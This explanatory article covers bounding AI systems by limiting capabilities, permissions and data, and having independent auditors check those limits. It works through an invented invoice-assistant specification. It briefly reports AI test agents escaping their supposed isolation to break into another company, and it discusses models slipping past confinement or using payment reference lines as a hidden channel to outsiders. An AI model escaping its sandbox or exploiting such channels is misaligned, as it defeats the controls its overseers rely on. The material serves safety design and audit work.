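# Bounded AI systems: limiting what an AI can do and what data it can reach before deployment, and having independent auditors verify the limits

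## What it means to bound an AI system and to audit the bounds

A bounded AI system is one whose designers limit its actions, abilities and data, and state those limits before anyone deploys it. In proposals for such systems, the developer writes down what the system can and cannot do, the system receives only the data its function requires, and an outside auditor checks that both limits hold. These proposals cover both ordinary office software and hypothetical machines far more intelligent than any human, so the same words often mean different things.

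In an invented example, a company uses an AI system, the invoice assistant, to handle 50,000 invoices a year (about 200 each working day) from 2,000 suppliers. The assistant may pay an existing supplier up to €5,000 per invoice, but it may not change bank details or write to anyone outside the company.

### Four things a limit can apply to

The assistant contains a model, the trained network that reads an invoice and proposes what to do with it. The system is the model together with its tools, data, permissions and surrounding software.

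A capability is what a model can do if someone tries hard to make it do it. If the company bought its model from a large developer, it can certainly write an email, and probably a persuasive one. A permission is an action that the surrounding software lets the system carry out, whatever the model is capable of. The assistant's software has no channel for outgoing mail, so the model can write a letter to a supplier but the system can't send it. Two people would therefore disagree about whether the assistant can write to suppliers if one looked only at the model's test results and the other looked only at the software.

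In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the model from the "joint system" in the same way. Software that lets a model use tools and take many steps in a row can expand what the whole system can do. Monitoring the model's written reasoning can reduce it, and a system can be expanded in some respects while it is reduced in others. The effects that people care about come from the joint system. Mateusz adds that restrictions around a model work only if the model lacks the ability to get round them. Removing a mail channel is less effective against a model that can break into software than against one that cannot, so a limit on permissions usually depends on an assumption about the model's capabilities.

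Limits on data work differently because they do not depend on the model's capability. The assistant needs the invoices, the purchase orders and the register of suppliers. It does not need the payroll, and it cannot leak the payroll if it never receives it. Drexler (2019) states the general principle in *Reframing Superintelligence* that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some things it was not given, but only within limits. For example, nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Inference still matters in the invoice example, because the assistant could conclude from a run of law firm bills that the company is probably in a dispute, even if no one gave it the legal files.

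Limits can also apply to computing power. A cap on the computation used in training restricts how capable a model becomes, and a cap on the computation used in operation restricts how much it does and how fast. The company with the invoice assistant doesn't control training, but it can limit the assistant to roughly the computation needed for 200 invoices a day. With a maximum of €5,000 per invoice, 200 invoices come to at most €1 million a day. An assistant that processed 2,000 could pay out €10 million without breaking the rule about single payments. A limit on the number of payments, set in the payment software, would control the total more precisely than a cap on computation, and a careful designer would probably want both.

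### Limits, good behaviour and supervision

Developers also train models to behave well, for example by refusing requests to alter bank details. In ordinary use, a trained model may refuse almost every time, but the ability stays in the network, and an unusual request or further training may bring it out again. A bounded design tries to make refusal unnecessary, either by removing the ability from the model, which is called capability removal, or by leaving the action out of the software.

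Supervising an AI system while it runs is different from bounding it or auditing its bounds, and people use the terms for it inconsistently. The EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the OECD's AI principles all rely on terms such as "oversight" and "control". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how people use these two terms in management and in AI, found the two confused, and proposed separate definitions. Control is operational, happens before or during deployment, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both.

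Both control and oversight can take place before deployment or during use. A payment ceiling in the software is control, and so is a clerk who approves each payment as it comes up. A monthly review of the ledger is oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, is oversight even before deployment, because it finds faults but does not itself prevent them. An automatic alarm for odd payments is also oversight, but it is useless unless somebody can then stop the payment. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that oversight meant to prevent harm requires control.

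Their category of control is broader than boundedness. They count training a model not to produce certain outputs as a control, and they describe that control as circumvented, rather than nonexistent, when a user reverses the training. A bounded system relies on a narrower group of controls, which are limits fixed in advance that do not depend on the model's tendency to follow them.

According to Manheim and Homewood, control requires either a clear prior definition of what the system may do or a human who can judge on the spot. Fuel injector pumps, for example, act too quickly for anyone to watch, so engineers routinely define their limits in advance by formalising every relevant part and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Manheim and Homewood think it is impossible to design controls that limit failures where the context shifts or the scope of action is open. The rule "pay no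 more than €5,000" is easy to define, but "pay only genuine invoices" is not, because nobody has written down what makes an invoice genuine in a form that software can enforce. The designer has to replace the second rule with limits that software can check (a known supplier, a matching purchase order, a maximum amount) and accept that some forged invoices will satisfy all of them.

An alternative to setting limits in advance is to have a person approve every action. A clerk approving 200 invoices in an eight-hour day would have two minutes and twenty-four seconds for each, which is barely feasible. But Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve predetermined decisions may add only a "veneer" of oversight to what remains an automated process. They also concede that limits set in advance can be harder to get right than live human review. For fast or cheap processes, those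 limits may still be the only workable choice.

### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a measurement. For example, testers might give the invoice assistant 2,000 test invoices, some of them forged, and count how many forgeries it pays. That count alone doesn't determine whether the assistant passes or fails.

An audit examines a claim against a standard and concludes whether the claim meets it. If the claim is that an AI assistant cannot pay more than €5,000 on one invoice, an auditor may well run an evaluation, but will also want to read the payment software, look at the permission settings and check whether the copy being examined is the one in use. A third-party auditor is an organization independent of both the developer and the deployer. The company's own staff lack that independence, even if their evaluation is excellent.

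Anthony Aguirre's idea of a guarantee connects bounding an AI system with auditing the bounds. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist calls for guarantees that limit what an AI system can do when it acts autonomously. He defines a guarantee as a probability plus a reason to believe it. Other safety-critical industries already publish expected accident numbers and mean times between failures in documents called safety cases. For an AI system, an evaluation often supplies the probability, and the audit examines the reason for believing it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, for example that a human can shut it down. Aguirre says such proofs are now possible for quite short programs and simple properties, and he calls extending them to AI very ambitious.

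### From least privilege to bounded AI

The oldest part of the idea comes from computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for protecting stored information. One was least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). The principle limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact. Both reasons apply even when the program is not malicious. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* describes another of the principles, economy of mechanism, which favors simple designs because people can test and validate them more easily than complicated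 ones.

The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper defines some of the ideas used here. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them, which is very nearly the invoice assistant's situation. To "certify" is to check that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. Modern readers may misread "capability", which in the paper means an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access and is closer to what this subject now calls a permission.

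A similar idea came up in the debate about very advanced AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* repeats, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he does, but it does not try to maximise any goal. It shows a route, and a person decides whether to drive it. The tool approach thus limits what an AI does without limiting its intelligence. The invoice assistant is not a tool in this sense, because it makes payments itself. A tool version would prepare the payments for a clerk to release. Critics objected early on, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes, among other objections, that people can misuse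 even a safely confined tool.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of measure "capability control". The term covers ways of limiting what a superintelligent system can do, as opposed to shaping its goals. Bostrom's methods included confining the system, restricting its intelligence or information, and setting tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger. He regarded them as temporary and auxiliary at best.

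Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, worked out in more detail how developers might restrict what an AI system knows. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagined an AI system that could improve other AI systems and proposed having it produce the smallest possible system that can still learn. Compression would remove vocabulary and facts, because these take up room and the smaller system can learn them later. Developers would then teach that system only what a particular job requires, which Drexler called "knowledge metering", and restart it from a saved copy between tasks so that it retained nothing from earlier ones. Drexler acknowledged that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system will infer from informal knowledge about the world, and that safe components may add up to a risky whole.

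By 2019 Drexler had developed this into a broad alternative to the single general-purpose agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a large collection of specialised services, including some that develop new services. His favourite example is a translation system, which could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still only turn one text into another, because each job has a definite beginning and end. Drexler limits the task and the resources for it. He expects ordinary optimisation to help, because off-task abilities cost money and developers who optimise for cost will remove them.

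Drexler wrote that competencies far from a system's task, such as vehicle guidance in a translation system, would be "reliably absent". That expectation has not held up well, because the industry has since built general-purpose models and sold the same model for thousands of purposes. The model inside an invoice assistant can very likely translate and write programs too. His argument about boundaries has held up better, because a component still cannot pass on information it does not have, however opaque its inner workings are.

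*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, starts from that opacity. Conjecture's stated goal is "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", where an aligned AGI would be a machine with at least human-level general intelligence that reliably pursues what people want. The post uses "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody knows how. According to Conjecture, developers normally give systems new abilities by adding more Magic, then discover what they have built after releasing it, as happened with GPT-3. With cognitive emulation, developers would instead assemble a system from parts they understand, keep the Magic to a minimum and record where the rest is. A system that plays chess, for example, should be good at it "for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

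The emulation is logical, meaning that it copies the steps of human thought and not the neurons. Conjecture hopes this will keep the system's abilities within a human-like range, which existing laws and institutions have some experience with. Its test is that replacing the people in any scheme with these systems should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. The proposal is attractive for auditors because they could inspect the system's parts. But Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying that competitors were racing towards more powerful systems, and its post includes no working example. Conjecture also warns that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm.

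In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and proposes that governments prevent systems from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He considers systems with one or two of these properties tolerable, though those with two need more care. An auction-bidding program, for example, is autonomous but not general or especially capable, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, is extremely capable in one narrow field.

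The main instrument is a hard cap on computing power for both training and operation. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce it by law and through security features in the chips, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would face strict liability for harm, developers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability, and regulation would tighten with risk. These proposals are mostly addressed to states and do not specify which permissions the company should grant its invoice assistant. The categories can also be hard to apply, since the assistant is a narrow system with a general model inside it.

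### The Convergence Analysis conjecture

The most explicit use of the term "bounded AI" is in Mateusz's post for Convergence Analysis. The post assumes, for the sake of argument, that the world will neither slow AI development enough nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. Mateusz argues that the remaining option would be systems that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, where they would still be constrained.

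The argument treats each AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for each capability, such as persuasion, chemistry or programming. The point's coordinates record how good the system is at each. One region of this space, D, contains the combinations of capabilities that bring catastrophic risk, because a system there could reshape the world without limit and nobody could interrupt it. Another region, B, contains the combinations that deliver a significant part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence. The argument focuses on the part of B that lies outside D, which the post calls the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". Systems in this zone would be very strong in some abilities and weak in others, and each would be useful only in certain fields.

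Mateusz conjectures that people can safely obtain the key benefits of superintelligence from systems in this zone. For that to be true, the zone has to contain enough of value, and developers have to be able to build systems that stay inside it. Since no one can measure a system's position exactly, the post proposes a second layer of protection, the ability to interrupt the system before its effects become unacceptable. A specification should therefore state how far the system's effects are bounded and how far people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. For the invoice assistant, the domain is payments to known suppliers. Inside it, the €5,000 ceiling bounds each payment, and a delay before the bank executes the transfer would let people interrupt it. Outside it, much of the limit on the assistant's effects comes from its having no mail channel.

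As evidence, the post cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and is very useful to biologists without being dangerous on its own. It also cites the unevenness of language models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but failed to play noughts and crosses optimally. AlphaFold shows that valuable bounded systems exist, but not that such systems could supply most of what people want from superintelligence. The unevenness was an accident of how developers trained models at the time. Mateusz acknowledges that it may disappear, in which case developers would have to shape models' capabilities deliberately.

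The post's examples show where that would be hard. A laboratory assistant that searches for drugs needs to read the literature and design experiments. Mateusz would forbid it skill in persuasion and the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere, which seem separable from the abilities it needs, at least in principle. A programming assistant needs to write software, and Mateusz would forbid it the ability to plant vulnerabilities. It is hard to see how a model could be good at avoiding security flaws but unable to create them. The post calls domains "high-risk" when their useful and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate, and says such domains are common. It excludes the automation of AI safety research as a whole because people understand that field too poorly to set the bounds.

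These questions became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and joined four other technology firms in a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, includes an external auditor.

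## Deciding whether a bounded system will do, and writing its specification

Before choosing a bounded system, a company should ask whether the job needs an AI model at all. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, examines two checklists that public bodies use when they buy AI. One, from the World Economic Forum, recommends describing the problem without reference to any technology, because this may reveal a solution that doesn't need AI. In the invented example, if every supplier sent its invoices as structured data, ordinary software could match the order numbers and amounts, and there would be little need for a model. If many of the 2,000 suppliers instead send scans and photographs in their own layouts, there is a reason to use the invoice assistant, because ordinary software handles such documents badly.

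### Comparing the task with the harm

The company can now list the capabilities the task needs and, separately, the capabilities someone would need to do serious harm with the system. If the lists barely overlap, bounding the system removes little that the task needs. AlphaFold can do its job without being able to deceive people or break into computers, so biologists lose nothing from the absence of those abilities. The overlap depends on which harms the company considers. A protein model's capabilities overlap more with those needed for biological harm, and its developers would have to make that comparison separately.

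Finding flaws in software is at the other extreme, because defenders and attackers need the same ability, and the product would be useless without it. Developers can still limit where such a model works by showing it only the company's own code, running it on an isolated machine and sending its reports to named engineers. But those limits have to hold against a model that is good at finding flaws in software, including the software that confines it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also supposed to be isolated.

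Most jobs fall somewhere in between. The invoice assistant needs to read documents, compare figures and judge whether an invoice looks right. It does not need to write to suppliers, edit their bank details or see the payroll, so the company can withhold all of these with almost no loss of usefulness. But paying a forged invoice takes the same ability as paying a genuine one, so the company can only limit the amount, recipient and speed of payments. If the possible loss within those limits is still too large, the sensible choice is to have a clerk release each payment or to leave the job to people.

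### Whether limits make a system uncompetitive

Critics of restricted AI have long argued that people won't keep using it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect that systems that act will displace systems that only advise. The first is economic. Once a machine does most of a job quickly, the time a human takes to approve its work limits the overall speed. If approval accounts for half the delay, improving the machine can at most double the speed. The effect would be stronger for the invoice assistant. If the model takes 10 seconds per invoice and a clerk takes two minutes and 24 seconds to approve it, a model ten times as fast shortens the whole process by about 6%, while removing the clerk shortens it by about 94%. Second, Gwern doubts that the human always adds safety. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, by around 2007,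 wins increasingly came from exploiting the other side's human errors, some as trivial as a wrong click.

Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more from less data. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool and can do better where action helps.

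These arguments are strong against a rule that humans must carry out every action, but weaker against a system that acts by itself within limits, as the invoice assistant does when it pays €3,000 to a known supplier. Trading programs already combine great autonomy with tight restrictions. Many of the actions on Gwern's list, such as deciding which part of an input to concentrate on or which data to train on next, take place inside the model or during its training, and don't require permission to send mail or move money. A bounded system would lose other actions on the list, such as free use of the internet. The proof applies to any limit, since an unlimited system can always imitate a limited one. But it assumes that the system has learned to hold back whenever acting would be a mistake, and designers impose limits because they can't count on that.

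Experiments support this reply for narrow jobs. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with and without checks, written in ordinary code, that block forbidden actions. With GPT-5, the checks raised task success from 59% to 72% for an in-car assistant. Success stayed about level for airline bookings, at 68% and 70%. For medical records it rose from 59% to 67%, but the 67% was not clearly different, statistically, from the 64% reached by an agent with cruder tools and no checks. The researchers suggest that checks can help because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the refusal and then looks for a permitted route, whereas an unchecked agent finishes with the wrong result.

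There is still demand for fewer limits. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. The page also argues that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven, regardless of what the engineers would prefer. If that is right, a company shouldn't rely on its model to stay passive, which is a reason to put the limits in the surrounding software.

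### Specialised against general models

Another objection is that general models often do specialised work better than specialised models. Drexler expected cost to favour specialisation, and there is some support for this. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues (2025) that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls that three open agent frameworks make to large ones. Both estimates concern narrow, repetitive steps in a fixed format, which make up much of the invoice assistant's work.

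The evidence on difficult questions is mixed. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, answered 84.7% correctly and beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. *FrontierMat* (2026) made a better-controlled comparison by testing one model before and after specialised training. The training raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on hard materials research problems from 36.7% to 55.4%, which was not significantly different from the 53.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

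In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3% on questions that combine scientific knowledge with visual evidence from experiments. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of specialisation. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, predicts that the benefit of building a model on the texts of one field will shrink as general models improve. It recommends training the latest general model further on the task, an approach it calls good enough for a growing number of jobs.

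Specialised training adds skills to a model but isn't designed to remove any. The Qwen model that learned materials science started as a general model, and its training wasn't meant to weaken its other abilities, such as writing persuasive letters. So specialised models are not bounded models, even where they outperform general ones. A company that wants a model without a certain ability has to use methods that remove capabilities, or rely on the system around the model to restrict it.

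Narrowing the system seems to reduce performance little when the job is well defined. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, and most did 10 to 30% worse, in relative terms, as general agents than in a single-domain setting. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) is the best counterexample. Its agent, OpenHands-Versa, had a few general tools and beat the best published results on three varied benchmarks by 9.1, 1.3 and 9.1 percentage points. Those tools let it run code, search and browse the web, and open files, and a bounded design would withhold much the same permissions. Open-ended work may therefore suffer badly from limits that would not hurt invoice processing.

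Published research offers the invented company little help in choosing a model for invoices. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) noted that there had been little systematic testing on real invoices. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) still treated the precision of general models without further training as an open question. The company should test a few candidates on its own past invoices and choose a small one if it does well enough.

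### The rival who builds the unbounded version

The hardest objection is that a developer who accepts limits may lose to a competitor who doesn't. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped to found, answers this for the case of countries racing towards AGI. It argues that uncontrollable AGI threatens the country that builds it more than any adversary does, so a lead would be worth little and would not last. It expects countries that understand this to restrict themselves and to cooperate in restricting others. It also claims that AI built for specific problems can deliver almost all the benefits people hope for from AGI.

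This reply depends on what governments believe. A government still has a reason to continue if it thinks it can control its system or that a rival is months from finishing, and one such government would be enough to cause the harm. The claim about benefits also rests on little more than examples such as AlphaFold and safer roads.

The reply also does not apply to ordinary commerce. A vendor that sells an invoice assistant with no payment ceiling does not endanger itself, because its customer bears the loss. For companies, the Future of Life Institute argues instead that voluntary commitments fail in a race, so the standards must bind everyone. For office software, a contract that makes the vendor reimburse wrong payments might have some of the same effect.

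### Purpose and operating conditions

Once the company has decided on a bounded system, it writes a specification that states the system's purpose and then the conditions under which it should work. Engineers of self-driving cars call a written list of such conditions an operational design domain. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but unsafe in city traffic or snow, so the list records which conditions its makers designed it for.

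*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. Khlaaf objected that most audits of algorithms looked at a system's general properties and ignored where and how people would use it. Khlaaf argued that this made the risks of general-purpose models impossible to assess, because the models had too many applications. Khlaaf drew a comparison with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

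*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the concept to agents built on language models and includes permission as well as physical conditions. For example, a robot might be physically able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy bars it. If a system runs outside its domain, the guarantees that depend on the domain no longer hold. Stettinger, in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, proposes using operational design domains for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

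To find out what the conditions and limits should be, Khlaaf has assessors work through five categories:

- the application
- the people involved
- the routes by which data enters and results leave
- the legally protected characteristics of anyone affected
- the assets at stake

The assessors consider how these combine and list the hazards. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers in some patients because its training images under-represent darker skin. The assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and rate it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratings are the weak part of this process, and Khlaaf concedes that nobody yet knows how to estimate them well for machine learning.

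Khlaaf also separates requirements that describe the job from requirements that prevent harm. A self-driving car's job may include getting into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement derived from it forbids crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. Safety engineers ask what damage a system could do while meeting its specification. Suppose a fraudster tricks an employee into entering a new bank account for a real supplier. The invoice assistant would then meet its specification by paying a genuine invoice, below the ceiling, to the account on the register, but the money would go to the fraudster. No rule about the assistant's own conduct prevents this, though a waiting period after any change of bank details probably would.

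The method can't find everything. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that a written operating domain depends on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what limitations to expect, and that engineers then use it to guide data collection and testing. A condition that nobody thinks of will therefore usually be missing from the tests too.

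### Lists of allowed and forbidden actions

A specification can list the actions a system may take and forbid all others, or it can list only the actions that are forbidden. The first kind is much easier to check. Suppose the specification allows the invoice assistant to use five functions. An auditor only has to list the functions available in the running software and compare them with those five. To check a ban on sending money to criminals, the auditor would have to think of every way money could reach one.

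Hong and colleagues used an automated hazard analysis to derive safety requirements for an assistant with eight tools for handling medical records. A person can read a list of eight tools in a minute, but the analysis produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many of these would have overlapped, and no medical expert had filtered them.

The same researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 85% did not state requirements that somebody could verify from the agent's actions. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents set verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. Five of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents did, because a fixed task and a small set of tools make it possible to list the rules in advance. Benchmarks show what researchers pay attention to, and companies may write better rules for their own products, but the results suggest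 that verifiable rules are easier to write for narrow systems.

A short list of allowed functions can still grant very broad permissions, for example if one of the five functions is "run any database query". Each function therefore needs conditions on its use. A few explicit prohibitions are also useful, mainly for later staff. Someone who adds a sixth function next year may not realise that it lets the assistant edit bank details, and a clause that forbids such edits makes the conflict visible.

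The last two parts of the specification are the required inabilities, which are things the system must be unable to do even if the model tries, and the data list, which names every source the system can read. Each clause also needs its own test because, as *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* puts it, "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." Trail of Bits similarly advised the US government in 2023 that an audit has to measure a system against verifiable claims about what the system is supposed to do.

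### How strong a guarantee to demand

The Future of Life Institute proposes deciding which clauses should be proved, and which need only careful inspection, by counting how many of Aguirre's three traits of AGI a system has to a high degree. Strong autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the developers did not train the system for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

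| Tier | System | Requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit its safety, including attack tests with and without access to its internals |
| 2 | Strong in two | Quantitative guarantee: national authorities approve an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Formal guarantee: national authorities certify a mathematical verification that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
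| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | No deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The institute cites US nuclear power plants, whose operators must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million, as a model for the quantitative tier. It puts AlphaFold in tier 1 because the system is intelligent but not autonomous or general. It puts OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, in tier 2.

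The invoice assistant is hard to classify under this scheme. It is probably autonomous, since it makes payments without approval and the institute counts financial trading bots as autonomous. Its generality and intelligence depend on whether one assesses the whole system, which only handles invoices, or the model inside it, which can do thousands of other things. The system belongs in tier 1, or in tier 2 if it reads invoices as well as an expert clerk. But if the classification is based on the model, and that model is strong and general, the assistant reaches tier 3 and the company would need a mathematical proof before deploying it. The institute refers to systems, which favours the lower tiers, but it also classifies bare models such as o3, which can move up a tier once somebody gives them tools and lets them work alone.

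A second difficulty is that the tiers depend on how many traits a system is strong in, regardless of the stakes. A narrow model that designs dangerous biological agents would be strong only in intelligence, so it would be in tier 1 alongside AlphaFold, with no requirements for its training and only a qualitative audit before deployment. A trading bot with €1,000 and one with €1 billion are also in the same tier.

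The scheme's three kinds of guarantee are more useful than its way of assigning them. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative systems should have more formal structure and explicit constraints as they receive more autonomy. A company can apply that principle to each clause of its specification. The code that enforces the €5,000 ceiling is short, so a formal proof of it is realistic. Nobody can prove that the assistant will recognise a forged invoice, so that clause needs a measured detection rate, with statistics determining the number of test runs. If 100 well-made forgeries arrive in a year and the assistant stops 95, the ceiling limits the company's loss from the other five to €25,000.

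### The invoice assistant's specification

The company and specification below are invented. The specification starts with the system's purpose and operating conditions, then covers what the system can do, what it cannot do and what data it can reach. It ends with one clause about performance and one about changes.

| Clause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The assistant handles supplier invoices and has no other use. | The auditor samples a month of activity records and looks for any other work. |
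| 2. Operating conditions | It accepts invoices in euros from suppliers on the register, up to 250 a working day. Software sends everything else to a clerk. | Testers submit an invoice in dollars, one from an unknown supplier and a 251st. All three must reach the clerk. |
| 3. Allowed actions | It can read an invoice, look up a purchase order, look up a supplier, request a payment or refer an invoice to a clerk. The software offers no other function. | The auditor compares this list with the functions in the running software. |
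| 4. Payment conditions | The payment software pays only if the supplier is on the register, an open purchase order covers the sum, the sum is at most €5,000, and nobody has changed the supplier's bank details in the past ten working days. | Testers call the payment function directly, without the model, and break one condition at a time. |
| 5. Totals | The payment software stops at €400,000 a day, and at €5,000 a month for any one purchase order. | Testers request payments up to each limit and then one more. |
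| 6. Forbidden action | The assistant may not change supplier records, including bank details. | Testers use the assistant's login to attempt a change. The database must refuse. |
| 7. Required inability | The assistant cannot send text to anyone outside the company. Its machine connects only to the payment software, the clerks' queue and three internal databases. The payment software writes the reference line on each transfer. | The auditor reads the network settings, testers try outside connections, and both inspect the reference lines. |
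| 8. Data | The assistant reads invoices, purchase orders and the supplier register. It keeps nothing from one invoice to the next. | The auditor lists everything the login can open and searches for stored text after a run. |
| 9. Forged invoices | Of forged invoices that satisfy clause 4, the assistant refers at least 95% to a clerk. | People who have not worked on the system write new forgeries, and testers count the results. |
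| 10. Changes | A new model, function, data source or use ends the approval until the auditor has examined it. | The auditor compares the versions in use with those in the last audit report. |

Without clause 5, a dishonest supplier could get around clause 4 by splitting a €20,000 bill against one large order into four invoices. Clause 7 limits the system but sets no requirements for the model. A stricter buyer might also require a model that cannot write harmful software, but a company that buys its model ready-made will find it hard to get one.

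### Repairing two bad clauses

Suppose an early draft of the invented specification said, "The assistant must not make suspicious payments." Nobody could test this clause, because it doesn't define "suspicious". Hong and colleagues found the same fault in published benchmarks, one of which tells the agent to refuse "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Splitting the clause in two fixes this. Clause 4 sets fixed conditions that software can check, and clause 9 uses a measured rate for whatever still requires judgement. Some suspicious payments will still get through, as they would have under the old clause.

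A second draft clause read, "The assistant must not share confidential information with outsiders." The clause didn't define "confidential", and "share" suggests email, which the assistant doesn't have. The drafters had overlooked that every bank transfer includes a reference line that the recipient can read. If the model wrote that line, it could send short messages to 2,000 outside companies. The repaired version, clause 7, blocks all text from the model to outsiders, whether or not it is confidential, and prevents the model from writing the reference line.

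Repairs of this kind often make a rule cruder. In an airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues studied, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software cannot decide what counts as asking, so the researchers suggest blocking the compensation function until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets nothing until somebody explains which word to use.

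Hong and colleagues analysed three sets of rules and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, with simple checks sufficing for nearly all of that 74%. The rest concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. A language model wrote one of the three sets, so the percentage may not hold for real companies' rules.

### Later uses and general-purpose models

A sound specification can fail without anyone breaking it, usually because people find the system useful and give it more to do. For example, the purchasing department might ask the invoice assistant to rank suppliers by price before the annual negotiations. The assistant already has the data and needs no new function, so clauses 3 to 8 don't prevent this. But the tests covered payments, and nobody has checked whether the rankings are right or treat small suppliers unfairly. Clauses 1 and 10 apply Khlaaf's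 rule that each intended use needs its own risk assessment, but they work only if somebody in the purchasing department has read them.

Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. If half the suppliers move to a new invoice format, or average prices rise until many ordinary bills exceed €5,000, the assistant will be handling different invoices from those the auditor saw. The clerks' queue will grow if prices rise, but a new format may go unnoticed, so the company should record the formats that arrive and compare them with those in the tests.

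The developer of a general-purpose model can't write a full specification for it, however careful the drafting, because the model is sold for uses that customers will think of later. The developer can't list all its functions or the operating conditions to test. The developer can still make narrower claims, for example that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, and an auditor can examine those. A full specification has to come from whoever puts the model to a definite use. The invented company can say exactly what its assistant does with an invoice, which the model's developer could not have done. A personal agent that controls the user's screen, keyboard and web browser has no definite use, so neither its developer nor the customer can write a full specification.

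## Removing a capability from the model

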